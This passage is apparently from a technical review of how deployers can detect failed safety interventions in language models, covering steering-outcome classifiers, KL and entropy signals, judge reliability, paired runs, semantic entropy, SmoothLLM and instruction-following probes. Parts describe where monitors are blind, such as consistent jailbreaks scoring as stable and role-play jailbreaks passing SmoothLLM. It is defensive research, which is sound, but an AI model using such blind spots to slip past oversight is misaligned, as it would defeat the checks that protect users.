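Four measurements at 28 positions give 112 numbers. SteerBoost adds the changes in norm, similarity and alignment after the first token, along with averages and extremes across tokens and layers. It also includes the steering strength α and the length of v. The classifier is a large set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

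Because successes are rare in the training data, Fan and colleagues gave extra weight to errors on the rarer labels. This helps the classifier recognise successes, but it usually inflates the probabilities given to rare labels. A deployer would have to recalibrate these probabilities before using them to estimate the chance of failure.

The training data, ASTEER, contains 1.4 million steered answers from Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each of the 150 traits, Fan and colleagues built one vector from average differences and tried it at 45 strengths, then built another from a probe's weights and tried it at 18. They used 50 prompts, so the answers cover only 7,500 pairings of trait and prompt, each repeated 63 times per model, once at each strength of each vector.

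Steering succeeded in 11% to 23% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of vector. The rates are low partly because the strengths tested were deliberately varied from far too weak to far too strong. As the steering strength α increases, the result changes from under-steering to success and then to over-steering, but the useful range differs so much between traits that no single strength works well overall. Success rates were 7% to 15% for formatting and surface traits, such as writing in capitals or using exactly three bullet points, and 13% to 30% for traits of tone and structure, such as politeness or asking a clarifying question.

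### How well SteerBoost predicts the outcome

Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on 120 traits, then tested it on those traits with new prompts and on 30 traits not used in training. The table shows macro-F1 for the full classifier, then for a version that receives only the steering strength and the vector's length.

| Model and vector | Full, seen traits | Full, unseen traits | Strength and length, seen | Strength and length, unseen |
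|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, averages | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, averages | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Llama, averages | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama, probe | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The two columns on the right raise doubts about using the classifier to monitor individual queries. Strength and length contain no information about the prompt, yet on seen traits they do nearly as well as the full classifier for one Llama vector and better for the other. Each trait's vector has its own length, so the classifier can probably use length to identify the trait and then predict from the strengths that worked for that trait in training. This doesn't work for unseen traits, so the scores are lower there.

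The activations add some information. On unseen traits, the four geometric measurements alone score between 0.65 and 0.72, matching or beating the full classifier in four of six cases. But these measurements also include the dose, because the deviation norm at the steering layer is α times the vector's length.

A deployer normally fixes one vector at one strength, as Ding and colleagues do in their benchmark. The strength and the vector's length are then constant, so the classifier has to use activations alone to separate queries where steering works from queries where it fails. Fan and colleagues do not report how well it does this. Their scores pool all strengths, including very weak and very strong ones where the outcome is easy to guess. They also found that outcomes varied less between prompts than between traits. Accuracy at a fixed strength is therefore probably lower than their overall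 figure of about 0.7, perhaps much lower.

#### Which errors it makes

Over-steering is the easiest outcome to predict, with recall between 87% and 93%. Recall for under-steering is 68% to 77%. The most common error is labeling successful steering as under-steering, which happens in 20% to 37% of successful cases. The two are easy to confuse because steering that is just strong enough looks much like steering that is slightly too weak.

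This error produces false alarms for a deployer. For example, a well-tuned vector might succeed on 700 of 1,000 queries, under-steer 200 and over-steer 100. If the classifier mislabels 30% of the successes as under-steered, it raises 210 false alarms. With 72% recall, it also catches 144 of the 200 real cases. Only about 41% of the under-steering flags would be correct, so the deployer could reasonably retry the flagged queries but should not block them. Flags for over-steering seem more reliable, and over-steering is probably also easier to spot in the text.

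The first two tokens account for over 75% of the classifier's feature importance for vectors built from averages, and somewhat less for probe vectors. A measurement's feature importance is the total amount it reduced the error during training. The result suggests that a monitor could decide almost immediately whether steering took effect. Later tokens may still be useful, because measurements at neighbouring tokens overlap and the trees may have used the earlier ones instead. Importance is spread fairly evenly over the layers, which supports recording several of them.

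#### Whether the second pass is worth it

The unsteered pass takes much less time than writing a long answer, because the model only reads the prompt and six more tokens, and it processes known tokens in parallel. If steering acts only on the tokens the model writes, the software can reuse its stored results for the prompt. The user still waits a little longer for the first word, and the deployer needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial services do not offer.

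Fan and colleagues also tested an ordinary probe on a single steered activation, which takes less compute because it needs no second pass. At its best token and layer, the probe was competitive with SteerBoost on seen traits and better for probe vectors. On unseen traits it lost 9 to 13 points of macro-F1, and the best position varied between models. They conclude that the paired comparison generalises better.

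But most deployers steer towards a few traits they know in advance, so they can collect labelled examples of those traits and search for the best position once. The single probe may be the better choice for them until someone shows that the second pass helps at a fixed strength.

The paired comparison is more clearly useful for choosing the steering strength. For each query, Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to rank all the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success. They generated full answers in that order and stopped as soon as a language-model judge accepted one. With up to 20 attempts, this reached about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. This task is easier than monitoring because only one of the attempts has to succeed and the judge still checks each answer.

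#### How far the results reach

All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Mid-answer recovery could be more common than the 3.8% that *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports for Llama-3.3-70B, because that figure includes only recoveries stated explicitly in the output.

Most of the 150 traits concern style, format or topic. None is refusal, and the closest to safety are a request for an explicit warning and the persona of a careful doctor.

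The prompts are few and ordinary, and new kinds of prompt can change the mix of failures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using prompts in English and four other languages. In the other languages, the intended concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the request. On non-English traffic, a monitor trained on English would therefore receive a higher proportion of over-steered answers than its training data contained.

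### Reading the model's next-token probabilities

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) looked for signs of failure in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Strong steering can make the model so certain of a few tokens that it repeats itself, or so uncertain that it picks words almost at random.

Their first signal measures how many choices the model effectively has. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, and its exponential is called the branching factor:

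Bₜ = exp(−Σᵧ pₜ(y) log pₜ(y))

Here pₜ(y) is the probability of token y at step t, calculated over the most likely tokens only. If four tokens are equally likely, B is 4. If one token has all the probability, B is 1. The normalised branching factor is the average over the T tokens written so far:

B̄ = (1/T) Σₜ Bₜ

In one example, Jafari and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards London in two ways. When they rotated the activations towards the steering vector without changing their length, the branching factor rose with steering strength, and the best answer scored 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the vector to the activations in the ordinary way produced no clear rise, and the best answer scored 0.06.

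#### Why rising entropy is ambiguous

The branching factor counts options without regard to what they are. It rises when words about London join the likely tokens, and it rises just as much when fragments of nonsense do. So Jafari and colleagues added a second signal, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵧ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

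They convert the steering vector itself into next-token probabilities, q, using the model's output step. They do the same for the activation before steering, giving p, and after steering, giving p̂. The signal is the drop in divergence:

Diff = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q)

A positive value means steering brought the model's predictions closer to the tokens the vector itself favours. The invented example below has three possible tokens, and both steered versions have the same branching factor.

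| | "that" | "London" | "##" | Branching factor | KL from q | Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector's own probabilities, q | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | | | |
| Before steering | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.89 | 0.98 | |
| Steered towards London | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.57 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Steered into noise | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.57 | 1.09 | −0.11 |

Jafari and colleagues found a real pair of this kind when they steered Gemma 2 9B towards Christianity. Rotation at a strength of 100 and addition at 260 gave almost identical branching factors over time. KL divergence fell with rotation, which scored 0.22, but hardly changed with addition, which scored 0.11. They chose this pair to illustrate the point, so it shows that the ambiguity exists but not how common it is.

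The KL signal, as Jafari and colleagues define it, needs no second pass, because the software has the activation both just before and just after it applies the vector. However, the signal measures the vector's effect only at the layer where it is applied. If later layers cancel that effect, the KL difference at the steering layer won't show it. The signal also relies on the model's output step to translate a vector into words, which works better for "London" than for a behaviour such as caution, which no particular words represent.

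#### How much these signals predict

Jafari and colleagues report 2,304 runs across nine concepts, two Gemma models, two kinds of vector, two ways of applying them and a range of strengths. Their prediction experiment has half as many distinct conditions, 1,152, probably because the count of runs includes each condition once for each of two judges. Each judge rated how strongly the text showed the concept and how coherent it was, and the score to predict was the product of these two ratings.

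A set of decision trees predicted this score from the steering strength and summary statistics of the signals, with an R² of 0.47 for one judge and 0.54 for the other. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. The reported errors imply that guessing the average would typically miss the first judge's score by about 0.10, and that the trees' predictions reduce this to 0.07. This gain is modest, and some of it may again come from knowing the steering strength rather than from the signals.

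A more basic problem for runtime detection is that every run started from the same neutral prompt, "I think". Without variation between queries, the results can show which configurations tend to work but not which queries will fail. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that the signals can predict effectiveness before the text is complete, but their own predictor uses signals that summarise all 30 tokens of each text.

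### Labels from a language-model judge

Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to assign the three labels. Jafari and colleagues used two models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither experiment had people label all the answers, so these predictors forecast what a judge will conclude, and their usefulness depends on the judge's accuracy.

Fan and colleagues had three people label 600 of the answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

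κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge's kappa was 0.83 with the human labels and 0.74 with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. If, for example, the judge and the human labelers each rated 40% of answers under-steered, 20% successful and 40% over-steered, they would agree on 36% by chance, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean they agreed on 89%.

The judge's errors affect SteerBoost's scores in two ways. If the errors are random, even a perfect monitor would score only about 0.9 against the judge's labels, so 0.8 is closer to the maximum than it looks. If they are systematic, the classifier can learn them and score higher by repeating them. Borderline answers are the most likely to be mislabeled, so label noise may partly explain why the classifier confuses success with under-steering. For some traits, such as writing in capitals or including a required phrase,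 a few lines of code could check the answer exactly and help separate these explanations.

Jafari and colleagues compare two model judges but have no human labels, and two models can agree while both are wrong. On 72 conditions, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84, so they mostly agreed on which texts were better. But Gemini's average score was 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that penalises such differences in scale, was only 0.23 on the raw scores and rose to 0.85 once the researchers put both judges on a common scale. The difference in scale hardly matters for comparing methods, but it matters a great deal for an alarm, because with a pass mark of 0.3, the average text would pass with Gemini and fail with GPT-4o-mini.

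Judges seem to do well when the question is concrete. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B labeled steered answers as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched one human annotator's 94% of the time. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with one person's on 50 steered outputs and found a moderately strong correlation of about 0.70.

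Questions of value are harder to judge. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges compared steered answers with the baseline and picked the one that expressed a value better, or called a tie. Their overall scores for the main method were almost identical, at +15.25% and +15.42%, but they agreed on only 59% of the 7,200 individual comparisons (kappa 0.39). Errors on single items can cancel in an average, so such judges are good enough to rank methods, but a per-query monitor relies on each judgment being correct.

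### What a version for refusal would need

SteerBoost's three labels do not fit refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often steered models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. Both rates rose as the steering strength increased. A refusal is therefore a success or a failure depending on the request, and a usable set of labels would look more like this:

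| Request | Steered answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | Under-steered |
| Harmful | Refuses clearly | Successful, if the model would otherwise have complied |
| Harmless | Helps | No harm done |
| Harmless | Refuses | Over-refusal |
| Either | Makes no sense | Over-steered |

The paired comparison would have difficulty detecting over-refusal. When a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, steering may have worked as designed and produced a large change in the intended direction, so deviation alignment would be as high as in a success. The monitor would need separate evidence about whether the request was harmful, and jailbreaks are designed to make harmful requests look harmless.

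*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives good reason to expect an early signal. In four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, a probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The models were not steered, so the probe predicts the outcome, not the effect of an intervention. A study with steering would have to show that the difference between the steered and unsteered passes adds information beyond what a probe on a single pass provides.

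An activation-based monitor would also have to outperform one that only reads the text. A model without visible reasoning often refuses in its first few words, so searching for "I can't" may be enough to detect a refusal by the sixth token. Ri and colleagues ran a text-only control and found that the first reasoning token itself predicted little. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Jafari and colleagues report a comparison with a monitor that reads only the opening words.

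Ri and colleagues offer a workable way to assign the labels. They counted a final answer as a refusal only if at least three of four guard models judged it to be one. People would still need to check a sample, because guard models can make the same mistakes.

The test data would have to include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and jailbreaks, since steering that works on plain requests can backfire on jailbreaks. Researchers would also have to run each harmful request several times without steering to find the ones the model sometimes complies with, since steering can prevent harm only on those. Most importantly, the vector and its strength should stay fixed throughout the test, so that the monitor's score reflects differences between queries.

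This method would need more changes to check other interventions. With a system prompt, the software can run the same answer tokens with and without the prompt and still compute the deviation norm and directional similarity. But there is no vector v to compare against, so researchers would have to build a reference direction, perhaps by averaging the changes on queries where the prompt worked. For trained refusal, the second pass requires the model as it was before safety training. A separate classifier does not change the model's activations, so this method cannot check it.

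## Comparing answers with and without the intervention

Most hosted models do not expose their activations, but a deployer who can remove an intervention, such as a system prompt, steering vector or fine-tuned weights, can still run the same inputs with and without it and compare the answers. A company that did its own fine-tuning can do this by loading the model's earlier weights.

Complete answers show effects that build up over the text, but they also vary by chance because the software samples each one at random.

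### The change in the next token

If the service returns next-token probabilities, the deployer can measure the change without sampling. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the intervention summarizes the change as a single number. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model has three possible first tokens, of which only "I" leads to a refusal ("I can't help with that").

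| | "I" | "Sure" | "Certainly" | KL from no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| System prompt A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| System prompt B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

For prompt A the sum is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.59 − 0.22 + 0 = 0.37. Prompt B has the larger divergence, but there the intervention only replaces one way of complying with another, and the chance of a refusal stays at 30%. A large KL divergence therefore shows that the intervention had an effect, but not that it helped.

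A very small KL is more useful for detecting failure. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any group of tokens can differ between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2). With a KL of 0.005, the total probability of the tokens that open a refusal can have risen by at most 5 percentage points, so the intervention has hardly changed how the answer begins.

The intervention may still take effect later in the answer. The software can check by feeding both versions of the model the same text and averaging the KL divergence between their predictions over several positions. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) averages it over 16 tokens. But many commercial services return only text, as Camargo (2026) notes in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, so their customers have to sample whole answers and count refusals.

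### Why one pair of answers is weak evidence

If a model refuses a query 90% of the time with the intervention and 40% of the time without it, a single pair of answers will show a refusal with the intervention and compliance without it only 54% of the time. In 36% of pairs, both answers are refusals, so the intervention seems to have made no difference. In 4%, the model refuses only without the intervention, so the intervention seems to have backfired.

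Repeated sampling helps, but it takes many generations. Suppose the deployer samples ten answers to one query with the intervention and ten without, and gets 9 refusals with it and 4 without. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the 13 refusals at least this unevenly. There are 77,520 ways to choose which 13 of the 20 answers are the refusals, and 4,440 of them give a split at least as uneven, in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4,440/77,520, or about 0.06, so even this large difference misses the usual 0.05 threshold after twenty generations. With 18 refusals in 20 against 8 in 20, p falls to about 0.002, but that takes forty generations.

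Showing that an intervention failed is harder still, because the two refusal rates are then equal or nearly equal. If the deployer gets 5 refusals in 10 both with and without the intervention, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −44 to +44 percentage points, which is compatible with both complete failure and a large success.

How much a model's answers vary by chance depends on the query. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. The rest got the same label all twenty times, so for most plainly harmful requests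 one answer is a fair guide to how the model responds.

Most of the unstable requests were borderline. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material fell below Larsen's stability threshold, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to each request shared a label. None of the requests about self-harm fell below the threshold.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness but not all of it. Qwen 2.5 7B produced the same text on all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of rounding differences when the hardware processes requests in batches. On 9 of the 154 requests where all five answers were identical, the judge still gave them different labels. Before attributing a difference to the intervention, a deployer should therefore run the protected system repeatedly on the same requests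 and measure how often the label changes.

#### Using the same random numbers twice

Using the same random numbers in both runs can reduce the number of samples needed. A common sampling method adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If these random numbers are the same in both runs, an intervention that leaves the probabilities unchanged produces the same answer word for word, which makes complete failure much easier to recognise.

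Shared random numbers also help when the intervention works. The refusal in the example above can be treated as a single choice between two tokens, where the probability of refusal is 90% with the intervention and 40% without it. The pair then shows a change towards refusal 50% of the time and never an apparent backfire. The variance of the difference falls from 0.33 with independent random numbers to 0.25 with shared ones.

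In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that sampling from two models with the same random numbers cut the samples needed to compare them by up to 75%. They compared different models, but they expect savings when the two models are similar enough, which should usually be true of a model with and without a steering vector. The benefit shrinks in long answers, because once the two texts differ by a word, the shared numbers apply to different sentences and the answers diverge further.

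In live use, one of the two answers already exists. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from a finished text, infer random numbers that could have produced it, and replay them on a modified model. This comes close to recovering Y₀, the answer the user would have received without the intervention. They found that narrow interventions had wide side effects. For example, steering aimed at gender changed unrelated completions.

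The method relies on an assumption about how the software samples, because two samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different answers when the intervention is added or removed. A deployer who runs the sampler and logs its seed can replay the actual random numbers instead of guessing them.

### Cheaper checks that leave the intervention on

A deployer can also test whether the protected answer is stable by sampling it again, rewording the query or adding small random errors to it. These checks show how easily the outcome could have been different. They don't need an unprotected run, so they don't measure the per-query effect.

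#### Agreement among repeated samples

To score agreement, the monitor groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. Five refusals and five compliant answers give 0.69, nine of one kind and one of the other give 0.33, and ten of the same kind give 0.

Disagreement among samples is a warning sign for trained refusal. Larsen found that in every model, the requests it complied with more often were also less stable, with rank correlations between stability and compliance of −0.47 to −0.70. If the samples disagree, the user's refusal was partly luck, and someone who asks again may get a different answer. Among requests that produced at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of tries to get one was two.

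Agreement is much less reassuring, because ten compliant answers score 0 just as ten refusals do. If a jailbreak succeeds 98% of the time, all ten samples will be compliant in 82% of cases, and the monitor will report a perfectly stable model. Repeated sampling removes random errors, but this error comes from the model's probabilities, which are the same in every sample. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on four attempts at autonomous research, describes a project that was meant to detect jailbreaks using semantic entropy but ended up with revised hypotheses about a "consistency confound".

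#### Rewording the query

Rewording a prompt tests whether the model's decision to refuse depends on the request or on its phrasing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five variants of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, then looked for cases where the model refused one prompt but accepted a similar one (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*).

The overall refusal rate was a poor guide to consistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts. But by the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals seriously conflicted with nearby prompts it had accepted, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

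That measure compares how the model processes the two prompts, and it rises as their wording diverges. The filter for preserving meaning was also fairly loose, requiring a similarity of only 0.60 on a scale where 1 is identical. Some of the conflicts may therefore be sensible responses to different requests. Any rewording check has this weakness, so when a rewording changes the answer, the deployer has to check that the request still means the same thing.

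The prompts were harmless, so these results concern false refusals. Rewording is supposed to be fair because the meaning stays the same, but for that reason a model can also be consistently wrong across rewordings of a harmful request. If a model accepts a role-play story as a reason to explain how to make a weapon, it will probably accept a paraphrase of the story too.

#### Small random changes and SmoothLLM

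*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early defence based on random changes. GCG, a well-known attack at the time, used computer search to find a string of odd characters that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. For some kinds of edit, changing 10% of the string's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A classifier labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the software returns one of the answers from the majority. If each altered copy has a probability α of no longer jailbreaking the model, the chance that the vote comes out safe is:

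P(safe) = Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the vote is safe 99.4% of the time when α = 0.8 but only 15% of the time when α = 0.3, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do, so its benefit depends on how often small changes break the attack.

Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) requires the attack to fail only with probability 1 − ε. Both guarantees assume that the attack is in an added string. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the character changes with rewrites such as paraphrases and summaries, and reported a better balance between safety and usefulness on three attacks.

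*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) later tested 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play stories, on six recent open models. On average, 13% succeeded with no defence, 15% with SmoothLLM and 16% with the rewriting version. A few wrong letters do not change the request in a story, so when the defence fails, it fails on all the altered copies, and their matching answers give no sign of the failure.

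Attacks on the model Phi-4 succeeded 24% of the time without SmoothLLM and 38% with it. The researchers conclude that the defence made the model less safe, but another of their results weakens the evidence for this. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model comply, yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under it. Sampling or labelling noise probably explains that rise, and it may explain part of the rise on Phi-4.

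### What a changed answer shows about its cause

Camargo argues that even if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference does not identify the part of the system that caused it. To prove this, let P be a model's next-token distribution and Q any other distribution over tokens that have nonzero probability under P. Adding log(Q/P) to each token's logit turns P into Q exactly. An observer who sees Q therefore cannot tell whether it comes from a model with adjusted logits or from a different model with no adjustment.

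In the earlier table, for example, adding 0.85 to the logit of "I" and subtracting 1.10 from that of "Sure" reproduces, without a system prompt, the effect of system prompt A on the opening token.

Camargo is mainly concerned with outside auditors, who see only a finished service that might contain undisclosed political or commercial steering. A deployer is better placed because it can change one component while holding the rest fixed, which can show that this component caused the difference. If the provider updates the model between the two runs, or a search tool returns different documents, the comparison also measures the effect of those changes. It is therefore best to run both versions at the same time, with the same documents and settings.

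Even a clean experiment shows only that the intervention changed the answer. A steering vector can change the answer without acting through the concept it was built for, and researchers have several controls to check for this.

#### Random and unrelated directions

The usual control replaces the steering vector with a random one of the same length. If the random vector changes the answer as much as the original did, the original probably worked by disturbing the model. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this control, with one random direction per model.

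One random direction is probably too few for a comparison. Luo and colleagues tested 320 of them on Qwen3-14B against a vector meant to stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they scaled each one until it caused about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and one in twenty had more than 55%, but none matched the real vector.

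Outperforming random directions is an easy test to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Luo and colleagues also tested directions that pointed partly the same way as the steering vector, and those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect. This suggests that there is a broad region of useful directions rather than a single direction that uniquely represents the concept.

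Shih and colleagues show why unrelated but meaningful directions make a better control. They gave models worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then used steering to restore the right behaviour. They scored improvement on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is the gain from copying in activations, at the steering layer and every later one, from a prompt whose examples had the right answers.

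| Direction, all at the same length | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Vectors from another task or from the model's own activations | At most 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random | At most 0.09 | 0.18 |

The past-tense vector for Qwen easily outperforms the random direction and would pass the usual control. But a vector built for a different task worked at least as well, so the improvement does not show that the past-tense vector carried anything specific to the past tense.

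#### Natural scale

Shih and colleagues' vectors scored 0.02 or less when shrunk to the size of the change that a correct demonstration produces. Copying the activation from a correct demonstration into the steering layer alone also achieved less than 2% of the reference gain. So in these two settings, steering did not work by recreating the model's usual state at that layer.

This gives deployers reason not to assume that a steered model will behave like one doing the task normally, particularly on untested inputs. It does not prove that the intervention failed, because the answers did improve.

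#### Changing the labels and reversing the situation

Another control keeps the vector fixed and changes how the test expresses the right answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters. In all five new arrangements, the vectors pushed more strongly towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the average push was 3.00 towards the old letter and −0.33 towards the intended meaning, or slightly away from it.

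A deployer who tested only the original layout would have concluded that the intervention worked. The result depends on the task, since on a dataset of moral judgements the vectors followed the answer's meaning more than its letter.

Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Steering improved the score on the wrong-user prompts for both models and both ways of scoring. In three of those four cases, it also lowered the score on the right-user prompts, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. This suggests that the steering vector made the model contradict users in general.

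The same idea applies to other interventions. To test a system prompt, a deployer can compare it with neutral text of the same length, because any long preamble might make the model more cautious. To test safety fine-tuning, the deployer could compare the model with one fine-tuned for as long on unrelated data.

### Where paired runs are practical

Paired runs suit audits best because an auditor can choose the queries, repeat them and wait for the results. They also work on a sample of live traffic, where drawing twenty answers for 1% of queries adds about a fifth to the compute used for generation.

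If the deployer only wants the average effect, it is enough to collect one pair per query across many queries. At the refusal rates in the earlier example, the average difference can be estimated to within about four percentage points from 1,000 queries with one pair each. These pairs cannot identify the individual queries where the intervention failed. With enough pairs from one language or one kind of customer, however, they can show that the intervention has stopped working for that group.

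Generating twenty answers to a single live query is worth the delay only when a mistake would be serious, for example before an agent makes a large payment. Even then, the result is only a rough estimate of how much the intervention affects the answers, and checking the proposed action directly may be a better use of the time.

The unprotected run is also dangerous. On a harmful request, it may write the instructions that the intervention is meant to prevent, and these can leak through logs, caches or a bug that returns the wrong answer. An unprotected agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, so it should run without access to real tools. The deployer can reduce the risk by stopping the unprotected answer after a few tokens. Alternatively, the unprotected model can score the protected answer's tokens without writing an answer of its own. This gives the KL divergence but doesn't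 show what the unprotected model would have written.

Paired runs also need a switch that turns the protection off, and ordinary traffic can be left unprotected by mistake. The flag that disabled Anthropic's classifiers for eleven months was such a switch. The unprotected route should have its own access rights and log, and any user request that reaches it should trigger an alarm.

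## Confidence signals and self-reports

A deployer who finds paired runs on live queries too expensive must detect failure from the protected run alone. The model produces several numbers, with almost no extra computation, that might indicate failure, and the deployer can also ask it whether something went wrong.

### What the cheap signals measure

The average log-probability of the tokens in an answer measures how predictable the answer was to the model. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, regardless of which one the software picks.

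Perplexity turns the average log-probability into a number of choices:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the text's perplexity is 4. Prompt perplexity is the perplexity of the user's text, so it can be computed before the model writes anything. It measures how familiar the wording of the request is to the model.

Stated confidence is the model's own estimate in words, such as "90 out of 100". A variant called P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether an answer is right.

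Confidence in the next word is a poor indicator of whether the answer follows a rule. Suppose a model splits its first token evenly between "I" and "Sorry", and both lead to a refusal. The entropy is 0.69 nats, although the model is certain to refuse. If it instead gives 98% to "Sure" and 1% each to "I" and "Sorry", the entropy is only 0.11 nats, and the model will almost certainly comply with the request. Many rules also apply to the whole text. A 60-word answer breaks a 50-word limit even if every word in it was highly predictable.

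### Following the same rule in ten prompts

Format rules are a good test for confidence signals and self-reports because a few lines of code can check whether an answer followed the rules. The benchmark IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of rule, such as a minimum number of words or an answer in JSON. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that pass IFEval still follow the rules when the prompt changes slightly, in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*.

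The IFEval++ benchmark adds nine variants to each prompt, all written by a language model. Three reword the prompt, and three add an instruction that does not conflict with the rule, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the task or the rule slightly, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A model passes a test case only if it follows the rules in the original prompt and all nine variants.

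The researchers tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open.

| Model | Original prompt only | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the highest score and the smallest drop, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest drop. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th on all ten versions.

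Badly written variants probably explain at most a small part of the drop, even though a single impossible prompt makes a model fail the whole case. The automatic check for faulty variants caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed ones, and GPT-5's score means that at most about a fifth of the cases could contain an impossible prompt.

If GPT-5 had failed each of a test case's ten versions independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten in 66% of cases. It passed all ten in 78%, so its failures cluster in particular test cases. This should make them easier to predict than random failures.

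#### Can the model's own signals predict the failures?

Dong and colleagues tried to predict, before generation, when Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would fail to follow a prompt. For each model they took 1,200 prompts, half of which the model had followed. They asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, its confidence that it would follow each prompt, and computed the prompt's perplexity. They also trained a linear probe on the activation at the last input token, using 400 other prompts.

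| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe on the last input token | 0.757 | 0.759 |

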